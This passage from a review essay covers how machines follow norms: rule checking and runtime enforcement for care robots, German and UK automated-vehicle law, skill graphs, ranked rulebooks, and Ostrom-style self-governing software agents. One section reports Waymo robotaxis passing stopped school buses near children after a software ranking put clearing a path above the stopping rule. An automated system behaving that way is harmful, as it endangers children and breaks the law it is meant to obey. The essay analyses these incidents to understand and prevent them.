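|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, home-help robot | 39 | 8 | 2 + 2 | Deployed |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 39 | 4 + 1 | Prototype |
| Health monitor worn on the body | 29 | 4 | 2 + 2 | Prototype |
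| Driver attention monitor | 28 | 3 | 2 + 1 | Prototype |
| Hospital emergency triage | 26 | 20 | 3 + 1 | Prototype |
| Checker for data-processing contracts | 26 | 4 | 1 + 1 | Design |
| Industrial robot arm | 20 | 8 | 2 + 1 | Prototype |
| Car that gives way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 20 | 1 + 1 | Design |
| Forest protection agent | 15 | 5 | 2 + 2 | Design |

The 233 rules contained 62 problems, about one for every four rules. The teams had already met to review the rules by hand and agree on them, so this is good evidence that careful people miss such defects. It is weaker evidence that outsiders could use the tool, because only eight people filled all the roles in the table, and all of them had co-written the paper, although they had not developed the method. They were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers.

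In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) describe a later version in which people write rules in an editor and choose which defects to check for. They ran a preliminary study with eight stakeholders to collect suggestions for improving it.

### Help from language models

An older checker compares rules two at a time and prints each conflict as a list of events separated by the word "tock", which marks one unit of time. Lawyers and ethicists find these lists hard to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to help them understand and repair the conflicts. Other researchers have used language models earlier in the process to help elicit rules and keep them consistent.

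This division of labour makes sense because a language model can draft a rule or an explanation and a solver can then check the logic. However, the solver cannot detect a rule that is logically consistent but wrong. If the model turns "ask before sharing" into "share unless she objects", the rule may still pass every formal test, and only someone who knows what the lawyer meant will notice the error.

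### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

Checking a rule set does not make a robot obey it. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a program that runs alongside a robot and enforces the rules. It uses the MAPE-K loop common in self-adaptive systems:

1. The monitor turns sensor data into conditions such as "the patient is asleep".
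2. The enforcer runs an executable model of the rules and works out which obligations apply.
3. The executor turns each obligation into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned.

Their example is a robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals in a rehabilitation centre. One of its nine rules covers a patient who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm. The robot asks permission to leave the door open. If the patient refuses, it closes the door and alerts a nurse, and the session does not start.

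The researchers generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions and fed them to the system through a small wheeled robot. The enforcer chose the expected obligation every time. The order arrived an average of 76 milliseconds after conditions changed, and never took more than 104. Evaluating the rules took less than two milliseconds of that time. The enforcer as a whole took about 44 milliseconds, probably because it also had to update its stored information and call the separate program that evaluates the rules.

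They also timed 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each basic rule and each exception as one clause. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, and was below 300 milliseconds at about 300 clauses. The rehabilitation robot's rule set has 23 clauses, so speed is not an obstacle for rule sets of this kind.

The perfect score shows that the program follows its rules correctly, but not that the rules are good. It also does not show that a robot can tell when the rules apply, because the test program supplied every condition. The researchers demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, but had not yet implemented the rule's time limits.

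That rule illustrates how much can depend on the meaning of "unless". When the patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

- if she did too few repetitions, it encourages her;
- if it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen what she would like to do;
- if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

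In De Sanctis and colleagues' logic, an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also hold, so a patient who strains her back but finishes every repetition is shown the next exercise. The researchers chose this order to avoid interrupting sessions unnecessarily, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary program. In the version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the last exception whose condition holds applies, so the robot would call the nurse under the same wording. A lawyer could easily approve the English wording without noticing this difference.

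### What these robots can do with norms

Following norms can mean at least three things in this research, and the evidence for them differs.

| Ability | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|
| Conforming to rules that engineers checked at design time | Tools find conflicts in rule sets and violations in models of a robot's program |
| Monitoring and enforcing rules while running | 750 simulated cases, and one rule on a real robot without time limits |
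| Revising rules when the context or the law changes | People can load a new rule set into De Sanctis and colleagues' system while it runs, but the experiments did not test this |

A test of ALMI's design illustrates the first ability. Its engineers had let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker produced a history in which someone fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the call for help came after five minutes instead of four. The engineers could then correct the design before building it.

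With the third ability, people still write the new rules. Calinescu and colleagues list adaptation to unfamiliar users and settings as an open problem, because a robot would have to notice that the norms had changed and then change its behaviour without losing the guarantees engineers established beforehand. Agents that change their own rules exist in much simpler settings, such as sharing a common resource.

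Rauwolf and colleagues consider the first two levels of their scale, perceiving norms and understanding them, to be little different from ordinary situational awareness. The rehabilitation robot reaches the second level at most, since it recognises when a stored rule applies. It does not reach the third level, prediction, because it cannot foresee that staff may stop closing doors for patients if the robot keeps leaving doors open.

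*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) ranks AI agents along eight dimensions, but a high rank does not imply that a system represents any law or custom. The paper makes "normativity" one of four conditions of agency, where the term means that goals guide the system's behaviour.

### What a self-model would add

SLEEC rules already depend on a description of the robot's abilities, because each trigger must correspond to something the robot can perceive and each response to something it can do. Engineers write this description at design time, and it becomes wrong when a part fails.

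Suppose ALMI's user falls while its microphone is broken. She says she is fine and wants no help, but the robot registers neither an answer nor assent, so it treats her as unresponsive and calls emergency support. A robot that monitored its own microphone could mark both her response and her assent as unknown. It could then ask her to press a button, or it could follow a separate rule for when it cannot hear.

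A self-model could also warn of a duty that the robot is about to become unable to meet. In the fetching example, the robot needed three minutes to abandon its task and two more to make the call. It can meet a deadline only if

time to stop the current task + time to respond ≤ time allowed

A robot with up-to-date estimates of the first two could refuse to start a task that it could not abandon quickly enough. If its network connection failed, it could use another channel to tell the carer's office, before anyone refuses medicine, that it can no longer report refusals.

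These benefits are plausible but untested. De Sanctis and colleagues leave recovery from faults to other parts of the robot's software, and their experiments include no failing sensors. Their enforcer has a model of the rules but no learned model of the robot. A simpler robot that follows the same rules and alerts staff whenever a part reports a fault might do nearly as well as one that tracks its own abilities. A useful experiment would be to break sensors at random and compare the two.

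### Whose norms count?

The people who write the rules decide which values a robot will favour, and so far most of them have been researchers. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts, but no patients or nurses, about their nine rules. All four experts were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules. For ALMI, potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to define the tasks, but this does not mean they approved the rules.

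Even the four experts disagreed about the reason for a rule that forbids the robot to share a patient's data without her consent. Two thought the rule protected her autonomy, while another saw it only as a legal requirement. They could still agree on what the robot should do, and this kind of agreement may be enough for many rules.

Townsend and colleagues say that consulting the people affected makes a set of rules legitimate, but they do not expect it to settle every dispute. People may discover through discussion that they disagree more deeply than they thought, and some moral conflicts may have no resolution. A robot can sometimes avoid the problem by following each user's preference, as with the closed door. This fails when two people in one room want different things, or when a patient and their family disagree about what the family may know.

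### Words such as "reasonable"

Laws and codes of conduct contain many words with no sharp boundary, such as "reasonable", "promptly" and "undue", which lawyers call open-textured. A court can decide what was reasonable after hearing what happened, but a robot has to decide before it acts, so engineers usually replace such words with numbers. For example, the rehabilitation robot's rules define "too warm" as 26 °C or above.

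A number makes the rule testable, but it can be badly wrong for a particular person. At 25.9 °C the robot ignores the heat, even if the patient is frail. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose representing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. For example, a room might be "too warm" to degree 0.3 at 24 °C and 0.9 at 27 °C (invented figures). The robot could weigh this degree of warmth against how strongly the patient wants privacy.

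This avoids the sudden jump at 26 °C, but somebody still has to choose the degrees and decide how to weigh them. It also doesn't capture how lawyers use "reasonable", which depends more on reasons and precedents than on a position along a scale. For words like that, the safest rule may be to send doubtful cases to a person. The engineers would then have to define "doubtful", though a mistake in that definition would do less harm. Traffic law raises the same difficulty for automated vehicles, which also have to rank conflicting rules.

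### Norms that nobody wrote down

Much of good care consists of things no one thinks to make a rule about, such as not discussing a patient's incontinence in front of her grandchildren. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they see no settled way to decide when a set of rules is sufficient.

De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rules are complete, so they define the robot as being in an "ethics-respectful" state when no rule applies. If the robot behaves badly in a situation that the rules don't cover, the enforcer will detect no violation and the logs will show full compliance.

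Written rules can also stay in force after the norms behind them have lapsed. Rauwolf and colleagues mention an Alabama law against adultery that stayed on the books because legislators thought repealing it would be politically difficult, although there was strong feeling against enforcing it. A robot that stored the law as a rule would not notice that the norm had lapsed. To find out, it would have to observe how people react when someone breaks the law, then judge whether they tolerate it because the norm has lapsed or because they have given up complaining.

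Townsend and colleagues ask for empathy from the people who design and program a robot. They do not expect to build it into the robot itself, because empathy depends on imagination. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) translated SLEEC rules into classical logic so that standard solvers could process them, but they insist that the whole system still needs a comprehensive ethical review.

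## Automated vehicles that must know their limits and obey traffic law

German law requires a driverless car to recognise its limits and to stop safely when it reaches one, whereas the makers of a care robot can decide whether it should keep track of its own abilities. The term "self-awareness" does not appear in the statute, but some engineers who work on the problem use it, as in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017). A driverless car must also obey traffic rules written for people, and the state of its brakes or sensors can determine which rules it is still able to follow. Driving therefore bears on both the claim about conflicting goals and the claim about norms.

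### Self-knowledge as a legal duty

Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5. According to the research service of the German parliament, the Bundestag (2026), a driver has to take over at level 3 when the system reaches a limit, while a level 4 car can bring itself into a safe state if necessary.

Germany's Road Traffic Act has separate rules for cars with and without a driver. If there is a driver, the equipment must recognise when she has to take over and warn her in good time. In 2021 parliament added rules for cars that need no driver. Such a car may operate only in an area that the authorities have approved. It has a technical supervisor, a person who can approve a manoeuvre or switch the driving function off from a distance, but who need not watch the car all the time. Section 1e requires the car's equipment, among other things, to

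- recognise its system limits, and bring the car into a "minimal-risk condition" when it reaches one, when a fault impairs the driving function, or at the edge of the approved area;
- do the same if the car could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law, then propose a manoeuvre to the supervisor and send her the data she needs to judge it;
- check any manoeuvre that the supervisor orders, and refuse it if it would endanger anyone;
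- report any impairment of its own functions to the supervisor at once.

A Bundestag committee proposed defining a minimal-risk condition as a standstill at the safest possible place, whether the car or its supervisor initiates the stop. The safest place depends partly on the state of the car, since one with failing steering may be unable to reach the hard shoulder. A research paper for the Bundestag (2023) lists the equipment required by section 1e among the conditions for an operating permit.

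The duty is narrower than computational self-awareness. A manufacturer could meet much of it with fault codes and thresholds that engineers set at design time, without the car learning a model of itself.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on results. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it has a feature that its makers intend to let it travel autonomously, and that can do so "safely and legally" in the places and circumstances they intend. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so the Act does not require perfect obedience to traffic law. The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe the aim as being at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

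German ministers had justified their law partly by the lack of harmonised international rules, according to the bill in the Bundestag's records. The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted such rules five years later, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of UN Regulation 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries under a different treaty, such as the United States. The Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to have a system for managing safety, test their cars in simulation, on tracks and on roads, document an argument that the car can safely handle the whole driving task, and monitor the cars after they go on sale, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The final edits to Regulation 185 changed the requirements for fallback,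 which is what a car does when it cannot continue driving (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

The treaty behind Regulation 185 gives member countries six months to object, so the regulation could not take effect before the end of 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as a beginning but warned against reading them as proof that the technology works.

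### How a car models its own abilities

Engineers have developed a fairly simple self-model for this purpose, the skill graph. Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues (2021), in *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs*, describe it as a directed acyclic graph, in which each node is something the car can do, arrows link it to the skills and parts it depends on, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. *How to Drive* (2024) explains that engineers draw an ability graph while designing the car and later turn it into a skill graph for monitoring the car on the road, though researchers do not always use the two terms consistently.

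The car updates a quality measure for each node as it drives. If this measure is a score between 0 and 1, a cautious rule gives a skill the lowest score among the nodes it depends on. With cameras at 1 and brakes at 0.5, "keep a safe distance" would score 0.5. If two parts can replace each other, the rule can use the higher of their scores.

A score of 0.5 does not tell the car where it will come to rest, so a measure in physical units is more useful for choosing an action. The following figures are invented:

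| Skill | Depends on | Normal | One brake circuit fails | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Brake circuits, tyre grip | 7 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Swerve | Steering, tyre grip | 4 m/s² sideways | 4 m/s² sideways | 2 m/s² sideways |
| See ahead | Cameras, laser scanner | 60 m | 60 m | 60 m |
| Stop within the visible distance | Brake, see ahead | Up to 29 m/s | Up to 20 m/s | Up to 20 m/s |

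The last row is calculated from the figures for braking and viewing distance. A car that decelerates at a from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so within 60 metres it can stop from a speed of up to √(2 · a · 60). Both problems halve the braking, but only the slippery road also weakens the steering. A graph that records the cause distinguishes the two.

Whether a skill is good enough depends on the situation, as *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) stresses. Braking at 3.5 m/s² is more than enough for a distant red light but not enough for a child who runs out from behind a van.

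The car also has to detect when its brakes have weakened. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) mentions a proposal for occasional "self-characterization" manoeuvres, in which a car tests what it can still do. For example, it might brake briefly on an empty road. A gentle test would reveal a failed brake circuit more reliably than it would show how hard the car can brake, which only a hard stop can measure.

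Experts usually build skill graphs by hand, and Jatzkowski and colleagues warn that this leads to errors, especially when a company extends the conditions in which its cars may drive. They propose storing the experts' knowledge in a database and generating the graph from it, so that each such change updates the graph automatically. According to *How to Drive*, there was still no graph in 2024 of all the abilities needed to drive safely on public roads. A car with a skill graph updates the ratings of its skills but does not discover which skills depend on which parts. In that respect, its self-model is less ambitious than that of the four-legged robot that worked out its own body plan.

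### Leaving the conditions the car was designed for

A car with no faults can still encounter conditions it wasn't designed to handle. Engineers therefore specify an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car should work. The car then compares the current rain, visibility or road type with this domain, preferably detecting a mismatch early enough to find a good place to stop.

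Two recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, illustrate different ways that automated vehicles can fail to stay within their limits. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross. These cars had at least some of the relevant information but responded badly. The other recall concerned cars that might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo promised software to detect when a car is in such a zone, so a failure to recognize the zones seems to have been part of the problem.

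In both cases Waymo's staff narrowed the operating conditions while they worked on a permanent fix. They tightened the weather limits and updated the maps by 20 April 2026 in response to the flooding fault (NHTSA, 2026), and restricted freeway driving after the construction-zone fault. Staff, not the cars, identified these limits from the fleet's mistakes and then applied them to every car. This is often sensible, but it doesn't protect anyone the first time a car meets a flooded road.

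### Writing traffic law in logic

To check a planned path against the law, a program needs the law in a form it can evaluate. One common choice is temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false statements. G p means that p is true at every moment from now on. p W q means that p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does.

In Texas, a driver who meets a stopped school bus with its signals on has to stop before reaching it. She may go on when the bus moves off, when its driver waves her through, or when the signals go off. One formula for the waiting part is

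G (meets → (short W (moves ∨ waved ∨ off)))

where → means "implies" and ∨ means "or". The statement "meets" is true at the moment the car comes upon such a bus, and "short" is true as long as the car has not reached it. Another formula would require the car to come to a complete stop.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. If an engineer replaces "meets" with "signals are on", the rule starts afresh at every moment. If the bus driver then waves the car through and lowers her hand while it is alongside, the car breaks the rule whatever it does, because it is no longer short of the bus. If the engineer instead uses the stricter operator U, which also requires q to happen eventually, a car would violate the formula by waiting behind a bus that has broken down with its signals on.

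To evaluate "meets" in the formula, the car needs to identify the type of road as well as the bus, because Texas law lets oncoming traffic continue on a road with separate carriageways. Phrases such as "safe distance" need numerical values, which raises the difficulties already described for care robots.

A planner can generate several possible paths, predict the next few seconds of each, much as the consequence engine does, and reject those that break a rule. Sometimes every path breaks a rule, so engineers also measure how badly each path does so. For a speed limit, the measure might be how many metres per second the vehicle is over the limit, and zero for any speed below it.

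### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) use such measures to choose between outcomes, a method they applied to nuTonomy's cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome follows the rule and rises with the seriousness of the violation. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule.

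The rules need not be fully ranked. If no rule outranks any other, one outcome is at least as good as another only when it does no worse on any rule, as in Pareto dominance. If every rule ranks above or below every other, the highest rule on which two outcomes differ decides between them, as the first differing letter does in a dictionary. Engineers can also rank only the rules they are sure about and leave the others open. Censi and colleagues also work out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints. For example, a company could add a local custom below the existing rules.

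One way to weigh a breach of traffic law against other goals is to rank them in order of priority. If traffic law ranks above comfort and punctuality, no amount of time saved can justify a worse breach. But when every safe option breaks some law, the car can still choose one, which it couldn't do if each rule were an absolute ban.

Strictly ranking rules works poorly when risks are small. If "avoid collisions" comes first, the car must choose a path with a one-in-a-million collision risk over one with a two-in-a-million risk, even if the safer path breaks every lower-ranked rule. The car would repeatedly cross solid lines for tiny gains in safety, or not drive at all. Engineers can avoid this by treating any risk below a threshold as zero. But to set the threshold, they must decide how much collision risk to accept in order to keep a traffic rule, which is the kind of trade-off the ranking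 was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Half the braking and a solid line

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, when a pallet falls off a lorry and comes to rest 25 metres ahead. A solid line separates the car from the oncoming lane, which is empty. The car has two rules, in order of priority. The first is to hit nothing, and the speed of impact measures how badly the car breaks it. The second is not to cross a solid line. This example leaves out reaction time.

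With normal brakes, the car needs 14²/(2 · 7) = 14 metres to stop, which leaves it well short of the pallet. With braking halved to 3.5 m/s², it needs 28 metres and hits the pallet at √(14² − 2 · 3.5 · 25) ≈ 4.6 m/s.

To go round, the car has to move 2.5 metres sideways. If it accelerates sideways at s m/s² for the first half of the time and decelerates sideways at the same rate for the second half, this takes 2√(2.5/s) seconds. At 4 m/s² it takes 1.6 seconds, and the car travels 22 metres forward. At 2 m/s² the car travels 31 metres.

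| Condition | Brake in lane | Cross the line | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Stops 11 m before the pallet | Clears the pallet, breaks the line rule | Brake |
| One brake circuit has failed | Hits the pallet at 4.6 m/s | Clears the pallet, breaks the line rule | Cross |
| Slippery road | Hits the pallet at 4.6 m/s | Clips the pallet at nearly 14 m/s | Brake |

The rulebook is the same in all three rows, and only the car's knowledge of its own abilities changes the decision. A single braking figure would not be enough, because it is the same in the last two rows.

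Here, an out-of-date self-model can delay a swerve until it is too late. Suppose a brake circuit has failed but the car still assumes it can decelerate at 7 m/s². It brakes, and after half a second it detects that it is slowing too little. By then it is travelling at 12.25 m/s with 18.4 metres left, which is no longer enough to swerve across the line, because that would take 19.4 metres.

The same knowledge is most useful earlier. A car that detects the failed circuit at once can slow to √(2 · 3.5 · 14), about 9.9 m/s or 36 km/h, and recover its old stopping distance of 14 metres. German law would normally require it to stop in a safe place, because such a fault impairs the driving function. A simple rule, "pull over if a brake circuit fails", would achieve most of this without a skill graph. The graph is more useful in the seconds before the car stops, and for losses too small to end the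 journey, such as slightly worn tyres in light rain.

German law also treats the solid line differently once the emergency is over. A car that has stopped behind the pallet may not drive round it on its own if that would break traffic law. It must remain stopped and propose the manoeuvre to its supervisor. This rule covers continuing the journey, so the emergency swerve seems to fall under another part of section 1e, which requires a system for avoiding accidents and gives human life the highest priority.

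### Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that was letting children off. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near the children and past the extended stop arm. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

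Austin, Texas, had many more. All 519 of the school district's buses there have cameras that record passing cars, and by 20 November the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. It demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused.

The company had changed its software by then. It installed the fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and reported a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

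In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars, but its transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that another two or three violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) dates the latest violations to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements, began its own inquiry on 23 January 2026.

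In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is fairly good evidence of better behaviour in Austin, where every bus has a camera, but in places without such cameras a car could pass a bus without anyone reporting it.

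People break this law constantly. Austin's police issued them more than 7,000 citations for it in about half a school year, against 24 for Waymo, but the rates cannot be compared without knowing how many stopped buses each group met. A police official pointed out that about 98 per cent of those who received a citation did not receive a second. Comparing repeat citations puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because its whole fleet has a single registered owner and meets far more buses than one private car does. Still, a fine may correct one driver's habits, while every robotaxi with the same software can repeat a mistake until engineers find it.

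### Perception, rules or self-knowledge?

In its recall report, Waymo attributes the violations of autumn 2025 to a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. A car waiting for a school bus would then sometimes compute that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path.

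On this account, the cars detected the bus and at first yielded to it, but the software then wrongly predicted the bus's behaviour and so misjudged the car's own effect on the bus. Lewis and colleagues count a system's knowledge of its effects on its surroundings as public self-awareness, and in these cars that knowledge was wrong. The error could cause harm only because the software ranked "do not block a priority vehicle" above "stay stopped for a school bus". Waymo says the fix reversed this priority. If the rulebook had ranked the school-bus rule highest, a car would have stayed stopped even when it computed that it was in the way.

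This case is evidence against the simple claim that self-models help machines follow norms. A simpler car that did not model its effect on the bus would have had no reason to move. The more elaborate self-model gave Waymo's cars a new way to break the law, and the ranking of rules did not stop them from doing so.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026 in which a car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

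Asking for help is what a car with some measure of its own uncertainty ought to do, and here a person gave the wrong answer. Whether the car should have accepted it depends on what its own sensors had registered. Suppose it had put the chance of active signals at 90 per cent, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance is still

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

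With nearly a one-in-three chance that children are crossing, the car should wait and ask again. If its own estimate had been 20 per cent, the same answer would have reduced the chance to about 1 per cent. The preliminary report does not give the car's estimate, how the software combined it with the reply, or why the assistant answered as she did. The German duty to check a supervisor's orders might not have helped, since it applies to manoeuvres and the assistant only answered a factual question.

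The other violations after the fix remain largely unexplained. They may have involved remote staff, missed signals, the old fault in situations that the fix did not cover, or something else. Some earlier violations may also have had a cause other than the software release that Waymo blames. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, a period that begins months before that release. NHTSA is still investigating the causes of the later incidents. The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause for the January incident, and *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (CBS News) says its inquiry will probably take 12 to 14 months, which would mean early 2027.

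## Software agents that make their own rules for a shared resource

In some groups of software agents, the agents can change their own rules. Each agent is a program that acts for one owner, such as a household on a local electricity grid or a firm that rents cloud servers, and nobody controls the whole group. By contrast, people make the rules for a care robot and the traffic law that an automated vehicle obeys. The smart cameras shared work among themselves, but their designers had fixed the rules of the auction.

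### A proposal for socially sensitive systems

In *Socially-Sensitive Systems Design*, Bellman, Botev and colleagues (2017) argue that agents like these should take account of one another as members of a society do. The paper requires agents to have social awareness, which is the ability to observe and model social matters and to reason with those models. It also requires social action, which means acting on that understanding to bring about a desirable state of the group.

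The proposal has three tenets. Suppose that several programs irrigate neighbouring farms from one water tank:

- Social values are preferences about the state of the group, its members and their relationships. One might be that no farm should lose its whole crop.
- Social relations are the ties between members, which differ in kind. Two farms that have swapped turns for years can rely on each other more than two that have just met.
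- Social organisation covers the network of contacts, roles and rank, such as which program reads the meters.

A program that models these things might give up water it could have used, because it will meet the same neighbour again and may need help in a drought. Bellman and colleagues think such apparent waste prepares a group for events nobody can foresee.

Engineers who practise value-sensitive design consider human values while designing a system. Bellman and colleagues want the system itself to represent those values at run time and to keep reorganising itself to suit them. They acknowledge that many values are hard to measure, and suggest treating these as constraints on the system's goals. Their position paper includes no experiment and leaves open how a program would represent something like trust within a community.

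### Ostrom's principles in software

The closest tested work is five years older. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) turned the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's findings into rules for software. They do not call the system they tested self-aware, but it is relevant to the claim about norms because its rules are explicit and its members can change one of them while it runs.

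Ostrom studied resources that many people use and anyone can exhaust. Game theory predicts a "tragedy of the commons", in which each user takes too much although all of them lose by it. A standard game shows the temptation in a group whose members also supply the resource. Each of n agents has one unit and contributes a share rᵢ of it. Its payoff is

uᵢ = (α/n) · Σ rⱼ + β · (1 − rᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the agents, α is greater than β, and α/n is less than β. With five agents, α = 2 and β = 1, each gets 2 if everyone contributes fully, and 1 if nobody contributes. But an agent that contributes nothing while the other four contribute fully gets 2.6, and the others get 1.6.

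Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that had avoided this outcome without selling the resource or handing it to a central authority. She identified eight principles behind the arrangements that lasted. Pitt and colleagues wrote six of them as formal rules:

1. Boundaries: it is clear who may use the resource.
2. Fit: the rules for sharing it suit local conditions.
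3. Collective choice: those whom the rules affect help to choose and change them.
4. Monitoring: members, or people accountable to them, watch the resource and its users.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. Conflict resolution: members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.

The seventh principle is that outside authorities respect the group's right to organise itself. This principle held automatically because the simulation had no outside authority. Pitt and colleagues left the eighth principle, which is about groups nested inside larger groups, for later.

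The formal rules separate what an agent can physically do from what it has the power or permission to do. A suspended member can still send a request, but the message has no effect because the member lacks the institutional power to make requests. The member can also take water without permission. This separation lets the group represent and respond to broken rules, whereas a simpler system would have to assume that nobody breaks them.

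### One round at a shared water tank

In the main experiments, the resource refills from outside, like a reservoir, so agents contribute nothing. In an example round with the same rules and invented numbers, five farms share a tank that can hold 100 units and now holds 60.

First, the members vote on how to share the water. A queue meets requests in order until the water runs out. A ration limits each member to the contents of the tank divided by the number of requests. In the experiments, agents usually voted for the queue when the resource was more than 75 per cent full. This tank is not that full, so the members choose the ration, which is 60/5 = 12.

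| Farm | Requests | Receives | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| E | 15 | 12 | 12 |

The farms take 53 units, which leaves 7. The member acting as monitor then uses 2 of those units to check one farm, and happens to pick D. The head, another member with a special role, suspends D from making requests for five rounds. D appeals. Under the rule in the experiments, an appeal succeeds if nobody has reported the agent in the previous 30 rounds, so D gets its rights back even if it took the extra water on purpose. Rain then adds 45 units, and the next round starts with 50.

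### How long the groups lasted

Pitt and colleagues simulated 120 agents, 100 of them members of the group. The resource held up to 10,000 units, and its refill rate changed every 50 rounds. A cheating member could take up to 20 per cent more than its allocation. Half of the outsiders could take from the resource illicitly, and the group removed any it caught. The researchers ran each setting 100 times, for at most 500 rounds per run.

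The last column gives the amount agents drew over the whole run, as a share of the theoretical maximum. All settings in this table used frequent checks on outsiders.

| Members | Principles switched on | What happened | Amount drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | Boundaries | All ran dry after about 140 rounds | 30% |
| All honest | Boundaries, fit | A fifth lasted more than twice as long | 39% |
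| All honest | Boundaries, fit, voting | All lasted to the end | 99% |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | Boundaries, fit, voting | Four fifths ran dry before round 140, the rest soon after round 300 | 38% |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | The same, with monitoring | Very few ran dry, but the group expelled far more than 50 members | 50% |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | The same, with graduated sanctions | None ran dry | 77% |
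| Half cheat, some make mistakes | All six | Very few ran dry, and more members stayed | 79% |

Graduated sanctions mattered so much because members made honest mistakes. In the settings with mistakes, 5 per cent of members took more or less than they intended. Suppose a different 5 per cent err each round, half of them take too much, and the monitor checks a tenth of the members. An honest member then has a 0.25 per cent chance of being caught in any round, and a 71 per cent chance over 500 rounds. If the first offence means expulsion, the group loses most of its honest members. Under graduated sanctions, a member is expelled only at the fourth offence, which about 4 per cent of honest members would reach.

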